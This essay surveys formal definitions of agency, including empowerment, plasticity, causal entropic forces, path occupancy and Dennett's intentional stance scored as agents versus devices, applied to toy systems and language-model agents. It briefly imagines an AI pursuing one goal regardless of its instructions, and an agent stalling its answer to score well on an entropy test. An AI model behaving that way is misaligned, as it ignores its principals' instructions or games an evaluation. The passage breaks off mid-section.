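Language-model agents score above zero partly because they sample their words at random. Song and colleagues' agents also had different goals on different runs, and the estimator's data didn't include those goals. In the grid, the goal was in the agent's instructions but not in its observations, so two agents could reach the same square and leave in different directions. In the data, this looks the same as free choice. If we send a perfectly obedient mouse left on half its runs and right on the other half, it scores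 1 bit when the record leaves out its orders and 0 bits when the record includes them.

Hidden goals cause a second problem. Suppose the obedient mouse twitches its left whiskers before it sets off to the left. The twitch predicts where the mouse will be a minute later, but only because the mouse's orders cause both. Preventing the twitch wouldn't change where the mouse goes, but EELMA would count the twitch as influence because it compares predictions and doesn't intervene on actions. Salge and colleagues say an experimenter has to rule out common causes of this kind.

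A better test would choose the agent's instructions at random and measure how much one can learn about them from the outcome. Ji and colleagues define effective empowerment in almost this way. They use a randomly drawn *skill*, a setting that selects one of several ways of behaving, instead of a single action. Because the skill is drawn at random, no third factor can cause both the skill and the outcome. An agent that follows each instruction without variation can still score highly. But an AI that pursued one goal regardless of its instructions would score zero, even though a test of agency ought to detect it.

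### Plasticity

Empowerment measures influence in only one direction, from actions to observations. Abel and colleagues define *plasticity* as the influence in the other direction, from what a system observes to what it does. They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. This criterion correctly excludes the random walker. Its steps change its position, but coin flips determine those steps regardless of what it observes, so its plasticity is zero.

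An agent's plasticity, or how much its environment influences it, equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent can't have both at their maximum over the same period. They imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can only react. In the last room, the mouse controls the light completely, so there is nothing to react to.

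Abel and colleagues note that every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because no observation could have turned out differently. Swapping the roles of agent and environment gives the earlier result that a deterministic agent has no empowerment. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, for example, Lucas and Precup (2026) searched for the policy that responds most to what happens in an environment with two states and two actions. The policy they found takes a fixed action in each state, and has about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment.

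A deterministic chess program that beats every human player would therefore not count as an agent if we calculate empowerment for that program alone. We could instead take the maximum over all the programs that might have been running, as the original definition of empowerment does. The chess program would then count as an agent, but it would have the same empowerment as a program that plays the first legal move it finds. Abel and colleagues propose a variant of plasticity based on an agent's memory or internal state instead of its actions. That may help with deterministic environments, but it requires access to more than behaviour.

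### Scores for the test systems

For the first five test systems, the table gives the empowerment of a single action over its immediate result. The figures for the language-model agent are EELMA's estimates, which relate each action to an observation from a randomly chosen later time.

| System | Potential | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random walker | 1 bit | 1 bit |
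| Thermostat | At most 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Rock in the pipe | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Cheese-seeking mouse | 1 bit, or 0.19 on ice | 0 bits if it sees the cheese and never errs |
| Language-model agent | Depends on its tools | 0.36 to 0.71 bits for three models on WebArena |

Unlike trajectory constraint, both versions correctly give the stone and the rock zero. But these objects score zero because we decided that they have no actions, and we can't use the formula to check that decision.

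Potential empowerment doesn't distinguish the mouse from the random walker, because both can step left or right. A thermostat loses its potential empowerment if its switch jams, but keeps all of it if it is wired backwards. Effective empowerment ranks the random walker above the mouse, which is the wrong way round. The mouse and the thermostat both score zero because each always does the same thing in the same circumstances.

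A language-model agent's potential empowerment can be enormous for trivial reasons. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model that can write 1,000 tokens to a file and read them back has about 16,600 bits of empowerment from that alone. An evaluator would have to decide which later observations matter, such as the contents of a database or the balance of an account. Empowerment is then a reasonable measure of how much access an agent has. Giving the agent a password raises the score and taking away a tool lowers it, although the model itself is the same.

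## Causal entropic forces: moving to keep futures open

Empowerment describes how much control a position offers a system, whether or not the system tends to seek positions that offer more. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) proposes a law of motion that would push a system towards positions with more varied futures, and suggests that tool use and cooperation could follow from it. Inside Science covered the idea in *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), reporting that a single equation "could describe intelligence".

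### A push towards varied paths

A stretched rubber band pulls back because its molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Physicists call this an entropic force, and it depends on the arrangements available at the present moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer replace arrangements with whole paths, running from the present state $x_0$ to a horizon τ. The *causal path entropy* of that state is

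$$S_c(x_0,\tau)=-k_B\int \Pr(x(t)\mid x_0)\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x_0)\,\mathcal{D}x(t),$$

where the integral adds up over all paths and the constant $k_B$ converts the result to physical units. The force is

$$F=T_c\,\nabla S_c.$$

The force pushes the system in the direction where path entropy rises fastest from its present position. The theory's two free parameters are the horizon τ, which sets how far ahead the paths run, and the causal path temperature $T_c$, which sets how strong the force is.

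The paths in this calculation come from ordinary mechanics plus random knocks from surrounding heat, without the entropic force. The force therefore pushes a system to where its future would be most varied if it drifted at random from then on, though its actual behaviour may be very different. Wissner-Gross and Freer name three cases in which the force disappears: when the dynamics are the same at every position, when the horizon is zero, and when neither the system nor its surroundings have any randomness.

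### Four simulations

Wissner-Gross and Freer first simulated a particle in a box. The force pushed it to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. They then simulated a cart with a pole hanging from it and applied the force only to the cart, which swung the pole up and balanced it. They explain that an upright pole needs less energy to swing to any other angle than a hanging one does.

The other two simulations imitate tests that researchers give to chimpanzees and crows. In the first, a small disc was stuck in a tube too narrow for a large disc to enter. The large disc knocked a third disc into the tube, which freed the stuck one. This raised the path entropy, which covers every moving part of the system, including those the force doesn't act on, because a loose disc can end up in many more places than a stuck one. In the second, a test of cooperation, two discs in separate compartments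 each had their own force. They lined up and pulled together on the two ends of a string, which brought a target object within reach.

Much of this depended on how Wissner-Gross and Freer set up the puzzles. They chose the walls, the sizes of the discs and which parts the force would act on. In the cooperation test, they also chose masses and drag that made pulling together work much better than pulling alone, and starting positions that made timing matter. Interesting behaviour appeared when the force was strong compared with the system's own energies and the horizon was longer than its natural timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a half-circle.

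No such force acts on real particles, and the science writer Ball notes in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) that the researchers simply imposed it. Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis objected in the *New Yorker* that the physics was made up. Ball replies that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under a different law, though he found a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up exaggerated.

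### Five squares and two random steps

Suppose a walker takes two random steps along a corridor of five squares, choosing with equal probability among the moves the walls don't block. From an end square, it has to step inward and then has two choices, so it has two equally likely paths and 1 bit of path entropy. From the next square, it has three paths with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, or 1.5 bits. From the centre, it has four equally likely paths, or 2 bits. Path entropy rises towards the middle, so the causal entropic force points inward.

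Now suppose a walker on an end square still tosses its coin, but stays put if the coin sends it into the wall. Every step then has two equally likely results wherever the walker is, so all five squares have 2 bits and there is no force. A third possibility is that stepping off the end stops the walk for good.

| What happens at the ends | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
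| The blocked move is unavailable | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| The blocked move is wasted | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stepping off ends the walk | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The physicist Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, makes this point about the original simulations. If each step depends only on the present state, path entropy is a sum of the entropies of single steps:

$$S(x_0)=s(x_0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[s(x_t)\mid x_0\big]$$

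Here $s(x)$ is the entropy of one step from state $x$. When walls remove moves, it is 0 bits on the end squares and 1 bit elsewhere, which gives the first row of the table. But in the 2013 simulations the random knocks have a bell-shaped distribution, and the entropy of a step depends only on the size of the noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, $s$ is too, so the path entropy is the same from every starting point and its gradient is zero.

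Kappen agrees that absorbing walls, which end a path, could produce a force, but says it would come entirely from the walls. He adds that the simulations have elastic walls, which only reflect paths and leave their entropy unchanged. The 2013 paper gives zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region, but this is true whether the walls remove those paths or reflect them. Kappen sees one possible exception, when the entropy covers only some of the moving parts. Those parts then no longer determine their own next step, so the sum above fails. He thinks this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the box or the pole.

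Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. Their simulated discs could still have moved as they describe, but if the objection is right, the formula doesn't explain why. Making the time steps ever shorter doesn't help, because path entropy then has no well-defined value. Kappen suggests using relative entropy instead, which compares the paths with those of a reference system. But Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one, and relative entropy is the same formula as trajectory constraint, so this fix would bring back the problem of choosing a baseline.

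### A version that counts only controlled variety

Path entropy also counts variety that has nothing to do with the system. A machine that tosses coins in the corner of a room adds 1 bit per toss to everyone's path entropy. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, remove this noise by treating causal entropic forces as a relative of empowerment. Their *generalised empowerment* is the most information that a sequence of actions can carry into a later sequence of states, with adjustable settings for how long the system acts and which states an observer records. In ordinary empowerment, the system acts throughout and the observer records only the final state. If the system instead acts once at the start and the observer records every later state, Tiomkin and colleagues call the result a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing, and the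 coin-tossing machine adds nothing to it.

The kicked version can produce a force even when noise is the same everywhere, because the calculation includes measurement error. A tiny push to an upright pendulum grows until the observer can detect it, while the same push to a hanging one stays smaller than the measurement error. Imprecise measurement is a kind of partial observability, which is the exception Kappen allowed.

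Tiomkin and colleagues tested three versions of generalised empowerment on a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. With a horizon of only half a second, each version swung the pendulum back and forth until it stood upright, which took about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment and 10 with the kicked version. Moving to where one's actions matter most therefore works for balancing, though with a different formula from the 2013 one.

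### Occupying future paths

A system that has found the position with the most open futures has no reason to leave it. In 2024, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed that agents try to use their possible futures as well as have them. Their agent chooses its policy to maximise

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

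which adds up the entropy of its own actions and of their results. The weights α and β set how much each kind counts, and γ, which is less than one, makes the distant future count for less. A dead agent has only one action available for ever, so death has a value of zero and the agent avoids it without any reward for surviving.

In open space, the best policy is a random walk, but food and danger change that. In a simulation with four rooms, the path-occupying agent visited every location unless each meal gave it too little energy. When it ran low on energy, it went to the food with almost no variation. An agent that maximised reward stayed near one food source most of the time, and a random walker starved early.

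Another simulation put a mouse in an arena with a cat. The mouse lured the cat around an obstacle to reach the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. For comparison, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran agents that maximised empowerment in the four-room world. These agents moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, along "highly predictable" paths.

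The designer still has to decide what ends a life and what supplies energy. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that these agents look goal-directed because of a hidden constraint to survive, which is introduced when someone divides the world into states and actions. The earlier version of the work, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space*, supports this by showing that if the agent's action entropy is measured only relative to the number of moves available, the best policy is a random walk even when some states are deadly. In the corridor, a random step scores the same on every square by this measure, so an end square is no worse than the centre.

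*Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle* (Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote, 2024) later applied the principle to a neural network whose weights never change. A path-occupying controller drove the network, and two of the network's units moved a simulated agent, which covered all the space available to it. A system with fixed weights can therefore behave in very varied ways if something keeps changing its inputs.

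### Turning the rule into a detector

These theories are rules for generating behaviour, and simulating a system that follows such a rule doesn't show us how to recognise an agent. To test for agency, we would have to calculate the path entropy at each position, then check whether the system tends to move towards positions where it is higher.

Suppose a walker in the five-square corridor steps towards the centre 80% of the time from squares 2 and 4. From those squares, it moves inward by an average of 0.6 squares per step. Path entropy rises by 0.5 bits per square in the same direction, so the walker passes the test. We have to leave out the end squares, because even a random walker has to move inward from them. But a ball knocked about at random in a shallow bowl could move in the same way.

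If there is cheese at the right-hand end and a mouse steps towards it 80% of the time, the mouse moves, on average, with the gradient on square 2 and against it by the same amount on square 4. With equal weight on the two squares, the match is zero. The detector misses the mouse because the mouse commits to one end, as people commit to one course when they sign a contract or board a plane.

The same record of the mouse's behaviour can pass or fail the test depending on whether the analyst includes hunger in the model. If hunger is included, a defender could say the mouse is a path-occupying agent because it needs the cheese to stay alive and keep moving. With enough freedom to add internal states and ways to die, an analyst could explain almost any behaviour as keeping the future open.

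Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, use the causal entropic principle to predict how groups decide. In their simplest example, eight animals choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but nobody knows which is which. Mann and Garnett assume that all the final options are equally likely for each animal. This gives the number $A$ who choose the first door a probability of

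$$P(A)=\frac12\binom{8}{A}\frac{4^A+4^{8-A}}{5^8}.$$

All eight then choose the same door 16.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a fair coin. Using a more general model of the future, Mann and Garnett derive a rule for an animal that watches others choose. If $A$ of them have taken one door and $B$ the other, it takes the first door with probability $(A+1)/(A+B+2)$. They point out that this matches Weber's law, a well-known regularity in how animals respond to stimuli, and that real fish tend to stay together when choosing between options.

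The prediction is definite enough to test, but it can't identify agents. Suppose there are two bent coins, one that lands heads four times in five and another that lands heads once in five. If one is picked at random and tossed eight times, the number of heads has exactly the same distribution as the number of animals at the first door. Mann and Garnett themselves say that the animals aren't actively trying to maximise entropy. Their assumption describes how little an observer knows about the distant future.

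### Could and will

dxu's view that an agent has few likely futures seems to contradict all of this, but the two views count different futures. Path entropy and potential empowerment concern what a system could do, while trajectory constraint concerns what it is likely to do. Over ten steps, the two can come apart completely:

| System | Paths it could take | Entropy of the paths it takes | Difference |
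|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random walker | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Mouse that always walks towards cheese on the right | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |

The last column shows trajectory constraint with a baseline of only the paths the system could take, instead of every path we can imagine. With this baseline, a system can be highly constrained only if many futures are open to it. The stone drops from the top of dxu's scale to the bottom, but the mouse stays at the top, so both views are true of the mouse.

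This is an improvement, but the score depends on what we mean by "could". For the mouse, we count every path its legs could take. If we count every path that shaking could give a marble on a slope, a marble that moves like the mouse gets the same score. To score the marble lower, we would have to say that being knocked uphill isn't one of its options, and we can't learn that from the record of its movements.

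Wissner-Gross and Freer's own theory produces systems that fit both views. A walker at the centre of the corridor has four possible two-step paths. Under a very strong entropic force, it would step off the centre and come straight back, so it would use only two of them. Returning to the centre keeps its future paths open, but it also means the walker rarely takes most of them.

An agent can also narrow its behaviour for a while to have more freedom later. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that began far from its only source of food. It went straight to the food, then wandered in all directions. Measurements of its behaviour would show a tightly constrained system before it reached the food and something close to a random walker afterwards.

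Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that a well-fed agent in open space does best by wandering at random, but by dxu's measure that behaviour has no constraint and therefore no agency. Watching the agent wander for longer won't settle the disagreement, because a walker that chose each step by coin toss would produce the same record. Moving the food far away would help, since only the agent would go after it.

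### The test systems on the entropy map

The detector tests whether each of the first five systems moves towards positions with higher path entropy, assuming that limits on its movement remove options.

| System | Movement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Has no randomness, so there is no gradient to follow | Fails, correctly |
| Random walker | Drifts inward only where it has no other move | Fails, correctly |
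| Thermostat | Moves the room towards its set temperature | Passes only if that is the middle of the possible range |
| Rock in the pipe | Stays where it is | Fails, correctly |
| Cheese-seeking mouse | Goes to the cheese, wherever that is | Fails, wrongly, when the cheese is at one end |

The thermostat's result is the oddest because it depends on the temperature setting. If the room can be anywhere from 5° to 25°, path entropy is highest at 15°. A thermostat set to 15° therefore passes the test, but the same device fails when set to 20° because it heats the room past that peak.

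A language-model agent with fixed weights can't literally follow a gradient, because there are no small steps between one tool call and another. An evaluator could instead take each available action, continue from it at random many times, and check whether the agent prefers actions with more varied continuations. Continuing with random tokens wouldn't work, because every position offers the same choice of tokens and so the same entropy, which is Kappen's objection again. The evaluator would have to measure variety in something else, such as the state of a database after each continuation. The test would still penalise agents for finishing. Submitting an answer usually ends the run and closes off every other future, so an agent that reliably completes its tasks would go against the gradient at the end of each one, and an agent that kept putting off its answer would score well.

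## The intentional stance as a contest between two explanations

A mouse looking for cheese doesn't always keep many possible futures open, but anyone who knows that it wants cheese, and where the cheese is, can predict where it will go. Dennett's account of beliefs and desires rests on such predictions. Other researchers have since turned his account into a formal test that compares two rival descriptions of a system, one as pursuing a goal and the other as a mechanism.

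### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a player could predict a chess computer's next move. The player could take the *physical stance* and use the laws of physics to trace the electricity through the circuits. This would work in principle but take far too long, so we mostly use it for breakdowns, such as predicting that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. A player who knew the program could take the *design stance* and follow its instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. By 1971, the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to do this. That left the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the position, then working out its best move.

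The same method works on a mouse. If it can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having studied mice in mazes. Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful when predicting a system from its physics or design is impractical and we have reason to think the system is well designed for its goals. For animals, that reason is natural selection.

The intentional stance rarely gives exact predictions. Dennett later estimated that in chess it usually rules out about 90% of the legal moves, which gives 3.3 bits of information per move if the remaining moves are equally likely. But Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, makes the strong claim that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from this stance really has beliefs, and that there is nothing more to having them.

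### The lectern that wants to stay put

It seems we could attribute beliefs and desires to almost anything, just as we could say that even a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Dennett's own example is the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He argues that this gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

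That reply seems to depend on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics, and who would no more need the intentional stance for us than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. Yudkowsky accepted a similar point about the driver on the way to the airport. Dennett argues that the Martians would miss a fact about the market that holds whether or not anyone notices it. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares, and still not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

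In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses compression to make this more precise. A picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form five black bars, we can send a short rule and a list of exceptions instead. A pattern is real if some such description is shorter than the full list of dots, even if nobody ever finds it. If noise flips a quarter of the dots, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern. If it flips half of them, the exceptions take about 900 bits and the rule saves nothing.

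The same data can contain two real patterns that conflict. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who predict a woman's behaviour from different accounts of her beliefs. Both do much better than chance, but they sometimes disagree, even about momentous decisions. He thinks there may be no further fact about which account is right.

Compression separates the intentional stance from astrology, which lacks its predictive success, but it isn't enough to identify agents, since the orbits of the planets also compress extremely well. To show that something is an agent, a description based on goals should have to be shorter than the best description without them, not just shorter than the raw record.

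### A goal against a set of rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up this contest. A *device* is a rule that gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* has a goal, and picks one of the best actions for that goal with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. Since an observer doesn't know the rule or the goal, Orseau and colleagues average over all the candidates:

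$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the record of inputs and *y* the record of outputs. The weights *w* say how plausible each rule *d* or goal *u* was beforehand, and π averages over all error rates from 0 to 1. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}.$$

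Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right. The cheese is on each side five times, and the mouse always goes to it. The device description needs two rules, one for each position. If we start with no idea what a rule will be, five identical moves in a row have a probability of 1/6, so the whole record has a probability of 1/36. The agent description, with cheese as the only candidate goal, has a single unknown, the error rate, and gives the record a probability of 1/11. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, the probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore 36/47, or 77%.

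If the cheese is on the right all ten times, both descriptions give that result a probability of 1/11, so the probability of agency stays at 50%, even after a thousand such trials. Kenton and colleagues make a related objection, that a system with only a few possible behaviours already has such a short description that attributing a goal can't shorten it further.

The agent description has a large advantage over the device description when the mouse succeeds in many different mazes. Suppose it runs ten mazes ten times each without an error, and every maze has one choice between two paths. The device description needs a separate rule for every maze, and the comparison favours the agent description by about 257 million to one. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues similarly that wanting food explains the many ways an animal seeks food in response to many different inputs, while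 no single chemical explanation covers them all.

### Steering a triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations. Described as an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons. Each description is scored by its *negative log likelihood*, which is −ln of the probability it assigns to the recorded moves. Lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds between the two descriptions by about 2.7.

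| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Taking a slow route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for device |

The odds here follow from the scores. For wall-following, Orseau and colleagues also report a probability of agency that implies odds of only about 31 million to one. This doesn't match their scores, but the device explanation is more probable either way.

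Most of these verdicts seem sensible. But the slow triangle, which took 66 steps to make a 36-step journey, gets a higher probability of being an agent than the one that went straight to its balloon. This probability measures how sure we should be that something is an agent, and a longer record can provide more evidence. It would therefore be a mistake to use the probability to rank systems by how much of an agent they are.

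The experiments also had no right answers to check the verdicts against. The experimenter could make the triangle follow any path, so a path that looked purposeful didn't have to come from a program with a purpose. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing them with human judgements.

One path headed for the magenta balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. An agent with a single fixed goal explains this path badly, scoring 92.1 against 64.5 for a device. Lower scores are better, so the odds favour the device explanation by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change goals with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, so that changes become rarer over time. The agent's score fell to 30.3, which shifted the odds to about 700 trillion to one in favour of the agent explanation.

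Letting agents change their minds was a single change to the model, but it turned the same path into overwhelming evidence for the opposite conclusion. The change is reasonable, because people do change their minds. The comparison was also uneven, because Orseau and colleagues didn't let the device switch from one set of rules to another.

### Random moves, missing goals and lucky rocks

The contest has only two possible answers, and random behaviour fits neither. Orseau and colleagues' method gave the random triangle a 92% probability of being a device. But assuming that all four moves are equally likely gives 100 moves a score of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than the score of either description. If chance were a third option with the same prior weight, it would get 95% of the probability. MEG, the score developed by MacDermott and colleagues, instead compares a goal's predictions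 with chance.

Someone also has to list the goals in advance. Orseau and colleagues consider describing the wall-following triangle as one that "wants to avoid walls", but they couldn't test this because it wasn't one of their four goals. If a marble's slope tilts left five times and right five times, and we list "reach the lower end" as the only goal, the marble gets the same 77% as the mouse. Adding many more goals leaves less weight for each. If cheese were one of a thousand equally weighted goals and no other goal fitted the mouse's ten moves, the device explanation would win by about 300 to one.

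The range of error rates causes a stranger problem. When there are only two possible moves, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 77%, because an agent that wants cheese and errs every time would do the same. The same reasoning raises the score of a thermostat wired backwards. Excluding error rates above one half would fix this.

Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that needs no hand-picked list. It uses a *Solomonoff prior*, which includes every computable rule and goal and halves the weight of each for every extra bit in its description. But a program that takes a goal and computes the best action is itself an input-output rule. If that program is *c* bits long, every agent is also a device whose description is *c* bits longer, so the odds in favour of agency can never exceed 2ᶜ to one, however long we watch. The value of *c* depends on the programming language.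 If the language had a built-in planner and *c* were only 3 bits, the odds could not exceed 8 to one.

A Solomonoff prior also doesn't account for computing time, and saving time is much of the appeal of the intentional stance. Dennett imagines a chess-playing machine built in a cellular automaton called the Game of Life. Predicting its next move from the automaton's rule means tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, whereas someone taking the intentional stance only has to find a good chess move. Orseau and colleagues suggest a different prior that penalises slow programs. They warn that everything might then look like an agent, because the prior would penalise devices for the time they spend computing but wouldn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning. They suggest possibly correcting this by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description,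 but they don't show that this is the right amount.

Finally, Kenton and colleagues object that the method can lead us to mistake luck for purpose, as with the rock in the pipe. Suppose we record the rock ten times at each of ten water pressures and list "stop the water" as the goal. If the device description needs a separate rule for each pressure, the method favours calling the rock an agent by 257 million to one, the same as for the mouse in ten mazes. Including the rule "stay put whatever happens" among the device descriptions would remove most of this advantage, but someone has to think of it. Kenton and colleagues instead exclude the rock because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

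### Consistent beliefs instead of better predictions

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that we know how a system works inside, and check whether we can consistently read its internal states as beliefs, instead of comparing two explanations. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters.

An interpretation in their sense consists of a decision problem and a map ψ that turns each internal state *m* into a belief, meaning a probability distribution over hidden facts. It has to meet two conditions. After every input, the new internal state must stand for the belief that Bayes' rule would produce. And the system's output ω(*m*) must be the best action π\* for its current belief:

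$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m))$$

Biehl and Virgo give the example of a machine that stores one number *m* between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. If *m* is 0.5 and the machine receives input 1, its update rule gives

$$\frac95-\frac{72}{5(0.5)+60}=0.648.$$

Nothing in this formula mentions beliefs. But suppose *m* is the probability that a hidden switch is in position 1. In the decision problem that Biehl and Virgo use, output 2 changes that probability from 0.5 to 0.45. Input 1 then has a 90% chance of appearing if the switch is in position 1, and a 40% chance if it is in position 2. Bayes' rule gives

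$$\frac{0.45\times0.9}{0.45\times0.9+0.55\times0.4}=0.648,$$

which is exactly what the machine stores. Its outputs are also the best ones for these beliefs, so it counts as an agent under this interpretation.

The beliefs must be consistent but don't have to be true, so mistaken agents cause less trouble here than for definitions based on results. But the updating must follow Bayes' rule exactly, which probably excludes every real animal. Checking this also requires access to the system's internal states, so the definition isn't a test of behaviour.

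The definition is also too permissive. We can interpret any deterministic machine as believing in a hidden copy of itself and earning a reward for doing whatever the copy would do. Its beliefs are then always consistent and its actions always optimal, so even a rock satisfies the definition.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a similar result using only behaviour. They pair a system with an imagined environment that sometimes signals success, and call the system's policy optimal if no other policy has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. They prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some such environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment where any departure from it makes success impossible. A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic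 policies that would each do just as well.

The stone, the clock and the rock therefore all have goals that specify their behaviour completely. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether agents and non-agents can be separated in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. The theorem confirms that having a goal isn't enough. But it doesn't take into account the length of the goal's description, and "do exactly what this stone does" is no shorter than the rule for the stone. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework provides no way to tell which interpretations are better, and that beliefs as contrived as these would rarely help to explain a real agent. Some preference for simple explanations still seems necessary.

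Limited memory changes the result. Suppose a driver has to go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, but can't tell them apart or remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns or never turns, he will fail, but if he tosses a coin at each junction, he succeeds one time in four. Random behaviour can therefore be the only optimal policy for a system with limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits will help explain why some interpretations are more natural than others.

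### Which explanation wins for each test system

Consistency alone accepts every deterministic system, so these verdicts come from the contest between agents and devices.

| System | Better explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Device, because wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path | Fails, correctly, unless the goals include least action |
| Random walker | Neither, but it has to go in one category | Device by 12 to 1 in the grid experiment |
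| Thermostat | "Heat when cold" and "keep the room near 20°" are about equally simple | Borderline |
| Rock in the pipe | Agent, if each water pressure needs its own rule | Passes, wrongly |
| Cheese-seeking mouse | Agent, once the cheese has been in several places | Passes |

The result for the stone depends on the choice of goals, because "minimise the action", the principle Feynman explained, predicts the stone's path as well as Newton's laws do.

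Dennett treats the thermostat as a borderline case because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about temperature. He imagines giving it more abilities, such as seeing people shiver and buying its own fuel. The more it can do, the fewer other jobs it would fit, and the more sense it makes to say it has beliefs about the room.

Fixed weights don't prevent a language-model agent from passing this test. Orseau and colleagues point out that the neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo could play well without looking ahead. Describing the network as wanting to win at Go takes a few words, while describing it mechanically takes a huge list of numbers. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, by Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents.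 It is responding to the view that an AI system has no real beliefs or desires because its outputs merely fit its inputs statistically.

That usefulness depends on how much we want to predict. A model with 32 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 512 billion bits to describe, far more than any ordinary goal. But the weights also predict details that the goal leaves open, such as the model's choice of words. If the weights saved 5 bits per token compared with the goal, the device description would become shorter overall after about 100 billion tokens. We would then reclassify the model from agent to device just because we had watched it for longer.

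The contest would also be hard to run on such a model. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. In these, a computer can work out the best move towards each balloon from every square. To test an agent that fixes software, an evaluator would need to know the best next action for every candidate goal at every step, and would usually have to rely on another model's guess.

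## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) compares a goal's predictions with random guesses instead of a mechanical rule's predictions. MacDermott and colleagues measure it in *nats*, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. One bit is 0.69 nats.

### From a goal to a prediction

A goal doesn't predict much until we say how good the system is at pursuing it. If we predict that a mouse always goes to the cheese, a single wrong turn refutes us completely. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a system could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that attains it, since a less random one would build in assumptions that have nothing to do with the goal. They then keep whichever of these model policies best predicts the real system, and subtract the score of random guessing:

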